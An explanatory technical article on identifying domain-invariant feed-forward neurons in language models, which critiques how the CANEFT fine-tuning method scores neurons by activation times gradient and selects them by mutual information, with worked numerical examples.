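# Finding domain-invariant neurons in language models with importance scores and mutual information

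## What is a neuron in a feed-forward layer, and what would make it domain-invariant?

A domain-invariant neuron is a small unit inside a large language model that is important for every kind of text, and as important for a statute as for a drug leaflet or a film subtitle. Researchers mostly look for these neurons in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's weights. *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces the best-known method, CANEFT, which adapts models to translation in several subject areas at once. Whether the neurons CANEFT selects are domain-invariant depends on the definitions of "neuron" and "invariant", and papers in this field don't agree on either.

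### The feed-forward layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many neuron studies, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

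A current feed-forward layer contains three matrices of weights, which go by the names gate projection, up projection and down projection in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). In Llama-3.1-8B the gate and up projections each turn the 4,096 numbers into 14,336. The layer passes the gate's results through a curve called Swish, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the down projection turns the 14,336 products back into 4,096 numbers. A neuron is one of the 14,336 entries in the middle. Its activation, in the account that Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give of a single neuron, is

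aⱼ = Swish(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

Here x is the token's vector after a rescaling step, gⱼ and uⱼ are the neuron's weights in the gate and up projections, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Swish(z) equals z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large. The layer then adds aⱼ times dⱼ to the residual stream, where dⱼ is the neuron's list of 4,096 weights in the down projection.

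Suppose gⱼ · x is 2 and uⱼ · x is −0.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × (−0.5), or −0.88, and the layer subtracts 0.88 times dⱼ from the residual stream. For another token, uⱼ · x might be positive, and the same neuron would add a multiple of dⱼ instead. Gerstner and Schütze rightly emphasize this change in sign. In a gated layer, saying that a neuron "fires" only when its activation is above zero, a habit from older layers without a gate, misses half of the strong effects.

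The original transformer's feed-forward layers had no gate, only two matrices and a simpler activation function. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated versions with a third matrix and got slightly better predictions at the same model size, but didn't explain why gating helped.

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. The count is more complicated for the many newer models that are mixtures of experts. Each block in these models holds many small feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) expresses a neuron's contribution in such a model as the routing weight times aⱼ times dⱼ. If the router does not select the neuron's expert, the contribution is zero regardless of the neuron's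 own weights.

### What papers count as a neuron

"Neuron" usually means an intermediate unit of the feed-forward layer. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses the word this way, as does *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), where each neuron corresponds to a row of the gate matrix, a row of the up matrix and a column of the down matrix. Two studies can still record different values for the same unit. *Sharing Matters* (2024) uses the output immediately after the nonlinear function, while *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the input to the down projection. For the neuron in the example above, the first convention would give 1.76 and the second −0.88.

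Jiang and colleagues count neurons differently, treating the three projections as separate modules and giving each as many neurons as it has outputs. The gate and up projections have 14,336 neurons each. The down projection has 4,096, each of which is a coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 neurons per layer and a little over a million in all. Their maps of the selected neurons differ between projections, with few in the down projection, so they seem to have selected neurons within each projection separately. But their importance formula identifies a neuron only by its layer and number, not its projection, so it is somewhat unclear exactly which quantity they scored.

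Other papers use definitions that depart further from the intermediate unit. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls any row or column of a weight matrix a neuron. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one dimension of the hidden state, which is the token's vector after a given block. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term in the same sense when it lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 4,096 neurons per layer.

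The choice of units can change the result of an analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are" against "the parent is". The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used the intermediate activations as units than when they used the layer's 4,096 outputs. They hypothesize that the nonlinear curve distinguishes the intermediate units by acting on each one separately, while no such step singles out the individual output coordinates. If that is right, the down-projection neurons in CANEFT are a less promising place to look for a distinct function than the other two kinds, and a finding about hidden-state dimensions does not carry over to intermediate units.

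### Loss, gradient, ablation and domain

The loss measures how badly the model predicted the correct text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 3.0 for one in twenty. Jiang and colleagues add this up over all the tokens of a reference translation.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves slightly from its present value. One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, which is why methods that must rank hundreds of thousands of neurons use them. A neuron's importance score is the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero.

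Ablation tests a neuron's function directly. The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation, runs the model again and checks what the model can no longer do. The replacement can be zero or the neuron's mean over a dataset. Arora and colleagues use the mean in their main tests. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, object to zero because a neuron may never take that value in ordinary use, so the damage can come from giving later layers unusual input and have little to do with the neuron's function. They instead substitute the activation from a slightly altered version of the same problem, such as a sum with one number changed, though zeros and means gave similar results in their experiments.

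A domain is a labelled kind of text or task, and the experimenter draws the borders. Yan and colleagues give the formal version. Two domains have different distributions of inputs, while the rule that leads from input to correct answer is the same or related. In practice the borders vary a great deal:

- Jiang and colleagues use IT, law, medicine and subtitles for German-to-English translation, with the Koran held back as an unseen domain, and education, spoken language and theses for Chinese-to-English, with science and microblogs held back. Their prompts also name the domain.
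- Han and colleagues mean something much broader, the four cognitive domains of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.
- Zhou and colleagues have nine groups, which cross content (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text) with format (free generation or multiple choice), plus code in generation form only.

The format in that last scheme affects which neurons rank highest. Zhou and colleagues compared the top-ranked neurons for the same content in the two formats and found an overlap of about 35% on average, against 61 to 67% between two samples of the same content and format. Law and medical questions can therefore differ in their top-ranked neurons because one set is multiple choice. A claim of invariance also applies only to the domains tested. Invariance across four subject areas of German-to-English translation is a fairly narrow result, since the task never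 changed.

### Three meanings of "domain-invariant"

"Domain-invariant" can refer to at least three properties of a neuron. One is *independence*, which means the neuron's importance score has the same distribution in every domain, so the score gives no information about the domain. Another is *importance everywhere*, which means the score exceeds the experimenter's chosen threshold in every domain. The third is *harm everywhere*, which means ablating the neuron makes the model worse in every domain. These properties sound similar enough that a reader might take any one as evidence for the others.

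Three hypothetical neurons show why that would be a mistake. Suppose there are two domains, law and subtitles, a typical score is 0.01, and a score above 0.05 counts as important.

| | Score in law | Score in subtitles | Average change in loss after ablation, law | Average change in loss after ablation, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
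| Neuron C | 0.002 | 0.001 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Neuron A is never active, so its score is independent of the domain, but it is useless. A search for independence alone would return every neuron like it, and real models can have many. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis (2024) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

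Neuron B is important in both domains, but the domain can be identified from its score, which is 0.4 for law and 0.1 for subtitles. It also has no net benefit, because removing it would raise the loss by 0.4 on half of the law sentences and lower it by 0.4 on the other half. The score is still 0.4 because it averages the sizes of these changes and ignores their signs. The same happens with subtitles, where the changes are 0.1 in each direction.

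Neuron C has the opposite problem, because ablating it hurts both domains, yet it would never be listed as important. The loss is nearly flat around its usual activation, so the slope and the score are both tiny. But the loss climbs steeply as the activation nears zero, which is where ablation sets it. The neuron's score also depends on the domain, since it is always twice as high in law as in subtitles.

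Each of these neurons has exactly one of the properties, so no property implies another. A fully domain-invariant neuron would be both independent of the domain and important in every domain, and ablation would test whether that importance is real.

Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for languages. They call a neuron "shared" if removing it noticeably changes the model's output in all six languages they tested. They call shared neurons "language-agnostic" only if removing them does clearly more damage per neuron than removing neurons tied to one language. Under these definitions, a model can have shared neurons but no language-agnostic ones.

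None of the three definitions excludes a neuron that does different things in different domains. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* points out that a single neuron often activates for unrelated inputs. A neuron could be important in law because it responds to a turn of phrase in contracts, and in medicine because it responds to dosages. The definitions would count it as domain-invariant even though it has two narrow functions.

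### Why look for them, and how CANEFT does it

The practical motive is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Jiang and colleagues criticize two common ways to do this with less compute. LoRA trains small added matrices that all domains share, so updates that improve performance on medical text can worsen it on IT text, an effect they call parameter interference. Adapters avoid this by using a separate module for each domain, but the number of modules grows with the number of domains, and a new domain has no module. They hope that retraining a few neurons that serve every domain would avoid both problems. This may not work, because interference could just as well be worst in these shared neurons, where a change affects every domain.

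Another motive is transfer between domains, which Yan and colleagues want for fields where no expert is available to write worked examples for the prompt. They use neurons to choose mathematics problems that might help a model with logic problems, and vice versa.

One reason to look for domain-invariant neurons is to learn how models generalise. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and finds some neurons on all seven lists. Under random selection, the chance of that for a given neuron is 0.005⁷, or about 8 in 10¹⁷. Exceeding chance is weak evidence of domain invariance, though, since a neuron with large activations on any text would easily appear on all seven lists. The overlap also varied by model. In Gemma-3-12B, at least 5% of the selected neurons were common across tasks, while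 in GPT-OSS-20B the list for PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, shared almost no neurons with the others.

In CANEFT, Jiang and colleagues first run the model on translations from each domain and compute the importance scores to identify neurons relevant to translation. Next they sort the scores into bins and calculate the mutual information between bin and domain label, which is zero when the two are independent. Finally they keep the 1% of neurons with the highest mutual information across all domains, the "consensus-aligned" neurons, freeze every other weight and fine-tune on 2,000 examples. This beat the best rival by a little over one point on average in BLEU, a standard score of overlap with a reference translation. They describe the selected neurons as capturing "domain-invariant translation mechanisms" while staying sensitive to the peculiarities of each domain. But high mutual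 information means that a neuron's importance varies with the domain rather than being independent of it.

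## How does activation times gradient measure a neuron's importance?

The importance score, which is the absolute value of activation times gradient, is a substitute for ablation that takes far less compute. Ablating the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B one by one would take more than 450,000 extra runs per sentence, whereas one forward and one backward pass give every neuron's score.

### The derivation

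Let h be the neuron's activation on some input, L(h) the loss as a function of that activation with everything else held fixed, and L′(h) the gradient ∂L/∂h. Ablation moves the loss from L(h) to L(0). Taylor's theorem expresses L(0) through quantities at the present activation:

L(0) = L(h) − h · L′(h) + ½ h² · L″(c)

L″ is the second derivative, or curvature, and c is some number between 0 and h. Dropping the last term, called the remainder, and taking absolute values gives the score:

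|L(0) − L(h)| ≈ |h · ∂L/∂h|

The estimate follows the tangent line from h back to zero. If the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, it predicts that ablation would raise the loss by 0.1. The estimate is exact when the loss is a straight line between 0 and h. Otherwise, the error grows with the curvature and with the square of the activation. The derivation also treats neurons one at a time, so it doesn't estimate the damage from removing two neurons that can substitute for each other.

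The score comes from work on shrinking image-recognition networks. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to decide which feature maps (the outputs of individual filters across a whole image) to delete. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021) applied it to translation models in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, to separate neurons that serve all languages from neurons that serve a few. Jiang and colleagues adopted the idea from Xie and colleagues and repeated the derivation with domains in place of languages.

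The derivation in the published AAAI paper contains two slips. Equation 4 correctly defines the change in loss from removing a neuron. Equation 5 should make the Taylor step, but it adds the slope ∂L/∂h to the loss without first multiplying it by h. Taken literally, this would make the size of the change in the example above 0.2 instead of 0.1. Equation 6 omits the ½ from the remainder, as Xie and colleagues also did. Equation 7 restores the factor h, so neither slip affects the score.

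### A neuron can matter and still score near zero

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and a neuron with activation h adds 2h to the log-odds of the correct one. If nothing else affects the choice, the loss is L(h) = log(1 + e^(−2h)) and the gradient is −2 / (1 + e^(2h)).

| Activation h | Probability of the correct token | Score | True rise in loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
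| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.278 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 0.691 |

At an activation of 0.1, the score is about 5% too low, which is accurate enough for ranking. At 3, it is too low by a factor of about 47. Ablation would cut the probability of the correct token from 0.998 to 0.5, but the loss curve is almost flat at 3, so following the tangent line back to zero gives only a small increase in loss. The score peaks near 0.64 and then falls, while the true effect keeps growing. Ranking by score would therefore put the neuron at 3 below the neuron at 0.1, although removing it raises the loss seven times as much.

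Suppose the same neuron has an activation of 3 in subtitles, which the model translates confidently, and 0.1 in law, where the model is unsure. The neuron would score as important for law and unimportant for subtitles, which is the wrong way round.

One neuron rarely determines a whole prediction, so a second version of the example is probably closer to practice. In this version, other neurons already contribute 5.8 to the log-odds, and this neuron adds 0.2 with its activation of 0.1. The score is now 0.0005, which matches the true change of about 0.0005, so removing this neuron alone does little harm. But the neuron pushes toward the correct token as strongly as it did in the first row of the table, where it scored about 180 times higher. A low score in a domain can therefore mean that the model is already confident there, even though the neuron contributes as much as it does in other domains.

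### Why the remainder does not vanish

Molchanov and colleagues ignored the remainder mainly because it took too much computation. They also suggested that the ReLU activation function encourages a smaller second-order term. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines. Xie and colleagues argued more firmly that with ReLU the first derivative tends to be constant, so the second-order term tends to zero by the end of training. Jiang and colleagues kept the conclusion without mentioning ReLU, which their models don't use. They also based their argument on the final stages of training on a domain, although they computed the scores on ready-made chat models before any fine-tuning.

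The argument is weak even for ReLU networks. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the loss curves as a function of the neuron's *output*. The neuron's own activation function acts before that output, so its shape doesn't matter, but everything after it does, including later feed-forward layers, attention, normalization and the final conversion into probabilities. In the worked example, the log-odds are linear in the neuron's output, and the estimate still fails because the loss is curved. Later ReLU units could at best respond in straight segments, with a corner wherever one of them switches on or off between h and zero.

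Gated layers also add curvature. When one neuron's output h changes, the gate and up projections of a later neuron both change in proportion. Their product therefore contains a term in h², even without Swish's own curvature.

Measurements in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) support this reading. The curvature of the model's output as a whole was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave an error above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

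It is less clear which later step makes the estimate inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that gradient estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 without normalization, which had seemed a likely cause. Attention is another possible cause. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the underlying attention score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that is 4.6 units, and the gradient at the starting point barely reflects the later increase in weight.

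### Integrated gradients

One remedy for flat spots is to sample the gradient all along the way from zero to h. This is the method of integrated gradients. In the form that Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, apply to feed-forward neurons, with the loss as the quantity of interest, the estimate is

(h / m) × [L′(h/m) + L′(2h/m) + … + L′(h)]

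where m is the number of steps. As m grows, the result approaches L(h) − L(0) exactly. For the neuron with an activation of 3, whose true effect is 0.691, five steps give 0.42 in absolute value and sixteen steps, the number Li and colleagues use, give 0.60. Placing the five sample points in the middle of each step gives 0.68, so the choice of points matters about as much as their number.

The drawback is the amount of computation. A faithful version scales one neuron at a time and leaves the rest alone, so it needs separate runs for each neuron, which the gradient was supposed to avoid. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided the method for this reason. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model of 8 billion parameters or more, and such a model has hundreds of times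 more neurons than heads. A faster variant moves many components along the path together, but each gradient then describes a model in which much else has changed too. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses such a variant and cites earlier work in which five steps were enough.

Zhang and Wang propose adding the curvature term to the estimate instead, which takes one more backward pass. In the worked example, the corrected estimate at an activation of 0.1 is 0.095, which matches the true value. At 3 the estimate is still wrong, at 0.059, because the curve is so flat there that its curvature is also tiny. A similar failure occurred in their experiments on one task in the small model Pythia-410M, where the single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the path into five corrected steps brought the error down to 18%.

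### Zero or another input as the reference

Attribution patching keeps the single gradient and changes the question. It estimates what would happen if the neuron took the value h′ that it has on a contrasting input:

(h′ − h) · ∂M/∂h

M is any measure of the output, often the gap between the model's scores for the correct token and a wrong one. Han and colleagues rank neurons this way in their study of 46 tasks. If M is the loss and h′ is zero, the formula gives the CANEFT score, apart from the absolute value.

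The choice of reference activation can greatly change how neurons rank. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "the key is" and 1.9 on "the keys are", with a gradient of −0.3. Its score is 0.6 if the reference is zero, but 0.03 if the reference is its activation on the contrasting input. A neuron that is always strongly active can therefore rank high with a zero reference while contributing almost nothing to the choice between "is" and "are".

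Either reference has a drawback when the goal is to find domain-invariant neurons. A zero reference favours neurons that have large activations on any text. A contrasting reference would discard neurons that do the same useful thing in both inputs, and those may be exactly the neurons we are looking for. Contrasting inputs are also hard to find for translation. Changing one digit in a sum gives an obvious contrasting input, but there is no equally obvious change to make to a German contract clause.

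The two references can disagree even when exact interventions replace gradients. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealized model in which several components support one decision. Swapping in another input's value for any one component reverses the decision, but removing any one component does not, because that closes only half the gap.

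### How well do the scores match real interventions?

Molchanov and colleagues tested the score by deleting feature maps one at a time and recording the change in loss. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and this change ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 across five combinations of network and dataset, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking by average activation gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.65. In one network, they also tried the mutual information between a map's activation and the correct label, which is not how CANEFT uses mutual information. This gave a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for the gradient score.

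Comparisons between layers were much worse. When neurons from all layers were put in one list, the gradient score's correlation fell to between 0.02 and 0.37, because the typical size of the scores differs from layer to layer. Dividing each score by the overall magnitude of its layer's scores restored the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78. The CANEFT formulas do not include this rescaling, so their raw scores are of little use for comparing the importance of neurons in different layers.

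The estimate's accuracy varies widely in language models. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang found an average error of about 20% of the range of true effects on two narrow tasks and 53% on completing factual statements. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that estimated and true effects were uncorrelated (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. For one type of change to the instruction, the sign was also wrong.

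The effects of single neurons seem easier to estimate than those of heads or layers. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of them per layer. They replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements and kept the rest. Reducing the total error to 1% of the total effect took 32 exact measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement and 5,664 for factual completion. The estimates probably work well because one neuron among thousands changes the residual stream very little, so the tangent line stays close to the curve.

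This is encouraging for CANEFT, but not decisive. The test replaced each activation with its value on a similar prompt, which is usually a smaller change than setting it to zero. The errors on a single prompt also tended to share a sign, and on some tasks a component's error recurred from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more sentences would not remove it.

Activation size alone is an even simpler measure, and in one comparison it did about as well. In Xie and colleagues' translation system, activation times gradient averaged 30.12 BLEU on one set of languages, against 29.89 for activation size, and 36.58 against 36.66 on another. But they retrained the model after choosing the neurons, which could hide a poor choice. Yu and Ananiadou ran a more direct test on Llama-7B, which originally gave the correct answer an average probability of 21.5%. Zeroing the ten neurons with the largest activations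 raised this slightly to 22.9%, while zeroing ten neurons they chose by their direct effect on the answer's log probability cut it to 9.2%. Activation size doesn't show whether a neuron is helping the correct answer or a competing one.

Given this spread, a gradient ranking is best treated as a shortlist of neurons to check. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), for example, ranks gated neurons by attribution patching on one set of examples, then freezes the top neurons on a second set and compares the effect with that of freezing random groups of the same size.

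### Averages, sums and absolute values

A neuron has a separate activation and gradient at every token, but the CANEFT formula uses one of each per sentence and does not specify how to combine the token values. Different ways of combining them give quite different scores. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, −1 and 2 on three tokens, with gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The products are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.2.

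| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Add the products, then take the absolute value | 0.30 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 0.70 |
| Take absolute values, then average | 0.23 |
| Multiply average activation by average gradient, then take the absolute value | 0.09 |

Only the first rule estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron throughout the sentence. The second adds up effects that would partly cancel, and its total grows with the length of the text.

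The same question arises when averaging over examples. Molchanov and colleagues average the products across an image, take the absolute value, and then average over images. Xie and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over examples. This order matters because the signed average is close to zero for every neuron in a fully trained network, although the individual values are not. Summed over the training data, activation times gradient is the rate at which the total loss would change if one scaled the neuron's output up or down, and training continues until no such adjustment helps. If the individual values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In that case the score measures how strongly the neuron's effect varies between examples, as it did for neuron B in the earlier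 table, whose good and bad effects cancelled.

The absolute change in loss is a sensible measure for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues used exact ablation to compare two ways of choosing which feature maps to delete. Deleting the maps with the smallest absolute effect on the loss preserved more accuracy than deleting those whose removal reduced the loss most. The researchers suggest that large changes together cause instability, even when each one looks beneficial by itself.

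Experiments by Li and colleagues show that the sign of a neuron's score is essential for understanding what the neuron contributes. They used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and kept the sign. Each question appeared in three versions, with the options in a different order each time, to filter out lucky guesses. They called the 100 neurons with the highest totals for a task "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad", then tested both groups by silencing them (setting the activation to zero) or exciting them (doubling it).

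In LLaMA 2-7B, silencing good neurons lowered accuracy by 42% of its original value, averaged over four language tasks, and exciting bad neurons lowered it by 45%. Exciting good neurons raised accuracy by 14%, and silencing bad ones raised it by 11%. Combining both kinds worked better, but Li and colleagues tried a range of mixtures and reported the best, so this result is weaker evidence than the separate ones. Using the absolute value of the score would have put both groups in the same list, although they have opposite effects.

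A high score may also reflect reliance on a pattern that doesn't transfer to other datasets. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to find neurons that drive confident predictions through patterns specific to one dataset. Removing these neurons improved results on multiple-choice benchmarks.

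The sign can also differ between tasks. Li and colleagues found neurons that helped with one task and harmed another. If the same happened across domains, a neuron could improve translation in law and worsen it in medicine but have an absolute score of 0.2 in both. It would then look domain-invariant.

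## How is the dependence between importance and domain measured?

A neuron can have the same average score in two domains even when its individual scores are distributed very differently. For example, it might score 0.2 on every law sentence, but 0.4 on half of the medical sentences and 0 on the rest. Both averages are 0.2, yet a single score is enough to tell which domain a sentence came from. Mutual information detects such differences because it compares whole distributions. Estimating it requires a score for every example, a set of bins and a table of counts.

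### The procedure

For a single neuron, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on every example (here, a sentence with its reference translation) and record the neuron's importance score and the example's domain.
2. Divide the range of scores into bins and replace each score with the bin it falls into.
3. Count the examples in each combination of bin and domain.
4. Divide each count by the total number of examples to get a probability p(b, d), and compute the mutual information.

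The formula for the last step is

I = Σ p(b, d) × log [ p(b, d) / (p(b) × p(d)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of a bin b and a domain d, p(b) is the share of all examples in that bin, and p(d) is the share from that domain. If bin and domain are independent, p(b, d) equals p(b) × p(d) everywhere, every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Any dependence makes the total positive. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

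CANEFT's equations don't quite fit together at the first step. Equation 3 averages the importance score over all of a domain's examples, which leaves four numbers per neuron for the four German-to-English training domains. Equation 9 then requires the probability that the score falls into a given bin within a domain, and a single average has no distribution to bin. Taken literally, the equations would put each domain wholly into one bin, and the mutual information would depend only on which domains share a bin. With four equally common domains, only five values are possible:

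| How the four averages fall into bins | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| All in one bin | 0 |
| Three together, one apart | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 1 |
| One pair, two apart | 1.5 |
| All apart | 2 |

Hundreds of thousands of neurons would share these five values, so ties would usually leave no clear top 1%. The method makes sense only if Jiang and colleagues kept a separate score for each example and binned those scores. They probably did, since their explanation of equation 9 refers to the score of "a data sample", but anyone reproducing the method has to assume it.

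### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has scores for 100 examples from domain A and 100 from domain B, sorted into three bins.

| | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Domain B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

The low bin holds 80 of the 200 examples, so p(low) is 0.4, and each domain has a share of 0.5. Under independence, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of all examples would be low-scoring ones from domain A. The actual share is 60/200 = 0.30, which is 1.5 times as many. This cell therefore contributes 0.30 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.175 bits. The other cells work the same way:

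| Cell | Actual share | Share under independence | Ratio | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | +0.175 |
| A, middle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, high | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.079 |
| B, low | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.100 |
| B, middle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, high | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.67 | +0.184 |

The contributions add up to 0.180 bits, or 0.125 nats. Identifying one of two equally common domains with certainty takes 1 bit, so the score provides a little under a fifth of the information needed. Someone who knows the score's bin can guess A for a low score and B for a high one, and will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without the score.

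The same number follows from entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a variable. The entropy of the bin is 1.5710 bits, that of the domain is 1 bit, and that of the two together is 2.3905 bits. The mutual information is the overlap between the bin and domain entropies, 1.5710 + 1 − 2.3905 = 0.1805 bits. Equation 9 in CANEFT starts from this identity but places it inside a sum over all bins and domains, although each entropy is already a sum. Read literally, that would multiply the result by the number of cells, giving 1.08 bits here, which is more than the domain's entire entropy of 1 bit. The second line of the equation is the standard formula, and the slip would not change a ranking in which every neuron has the same number of bins.

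It is also possible to split the total by domain. The per-domain information compares the distribution of scores within one domain to the pooled distribution:

I(d) = Σ p(b | d) × log [ p(b | d) / p(b) ]

where p(b | d) is the share of domain d's examples in bin b. It comes to 0.192 bits for domain A and 0.168 for domain B, and the average, weighted by each domain's share of the examples, is again 0.180. CANEFT's selection rule seems to need these separate values. Equation 10 keeps a neuron if its lowest mutual information across domains reaches a threshold γ, but equation 9 has already added the domains together and left one number per neuron.

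The mix of domains also affects the result. If domain A supplied 90% of the examples and everything else stayed the same, the mutual information would fall from 0.180 to 0.072 bits, because the domain would be much less uncertain to begin with. Jiang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random for neuron selection and don't specify how many came from each domain. Using equal numbers of examples from each domain, or weighting them equivalently, would stop the largest domain from dominating the pooled distribution.

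### Choosing the bins

Jiang and colleagues describe their bins as fixed, but don't say how many there are or where their edges lie. The choice of bins matters because importance scores probably have heavy tails, with many tiny values and a few very large ones. A sentence where the activation and the gradient are both large can score hundreds of times higher than a typical one.

*Equal-width bins* divide the range from the lowest to the highest score into intervals of the same size. Suppose 100 subtitles score between 0.01 and 0.02, 99 law sentences score between 0.02 and 0.03, and one more law sentence scores 5. Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 5 are each 0.5 wide, so 199 of the 200 examples land in the lowest bin. Because of this one outlier, the mutual information estimate is only 0.005 bits, even though the score separates the two domains perfectly.

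*Equal-count bins* each hold the same number of examples. With two of them, the example above gives the full 1 bit. However, these bins use only the order of the scores. The law sentence that scored 5 shares a bin with one that scored 0.021, so a domain with a few extremely high scores can look the same as a domain with many moderately high ones. Ties can also make equal counts impossible. If the router in a mixture-of-experts model does not select a neuron's expert for 60% of the examples, all of those scores are zero, and no set of edges can divide the examples into ten equal groups. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) describes a practical way to build such bins by starting with many narrow ones and merging neighbours until the counts are about equal.

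For heavy-tailed scores, a reasonable compromise is equal-width bins on a logarithmic scale, plus a separate bin for zeros. An outlier then stretches the range much less, and the bins still distinguish large scores from very large ones.

"Fixed" could also mean that all neurons share the same bin edges. This would be a more serious problem because the typical size of the scores can differ between layers. If the lowest edge is at 0.01 and a neuron's scores all lie between 0.0001 and 0.001, they all fall in the bottom bin, and the neuron's mutual information is zero even if its scores depend strongly on the domain. The ranking would then favour layers whose scores are the right size for the bins. Jiang and colleagues found more of their selected neurons in the lower and middle layers, which they attribute to the general syntactic and semantic features there. Shared bin edges could produce a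 similar pattern. Setting the edges separately for each neuron would rule this out.

The number of bins affects the measured mutual information. In the worked example, merging the middle and high bins reduces it from 0.180 to 0.125 bits, because the merged bin no longer separates B's mostly high scores from A's mostly middling ones. Binning cannot add information about the domain, so the true value for binned scores is a lower bound on the value for raw scores, as Paninski (2003) explains in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*. More bins bring the bound closer but leave fewer examples in each cell. *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (2014) describes the optimal number as hard to identify in practice, because a coarse grid misses local patterns and a fine one is too sparse.

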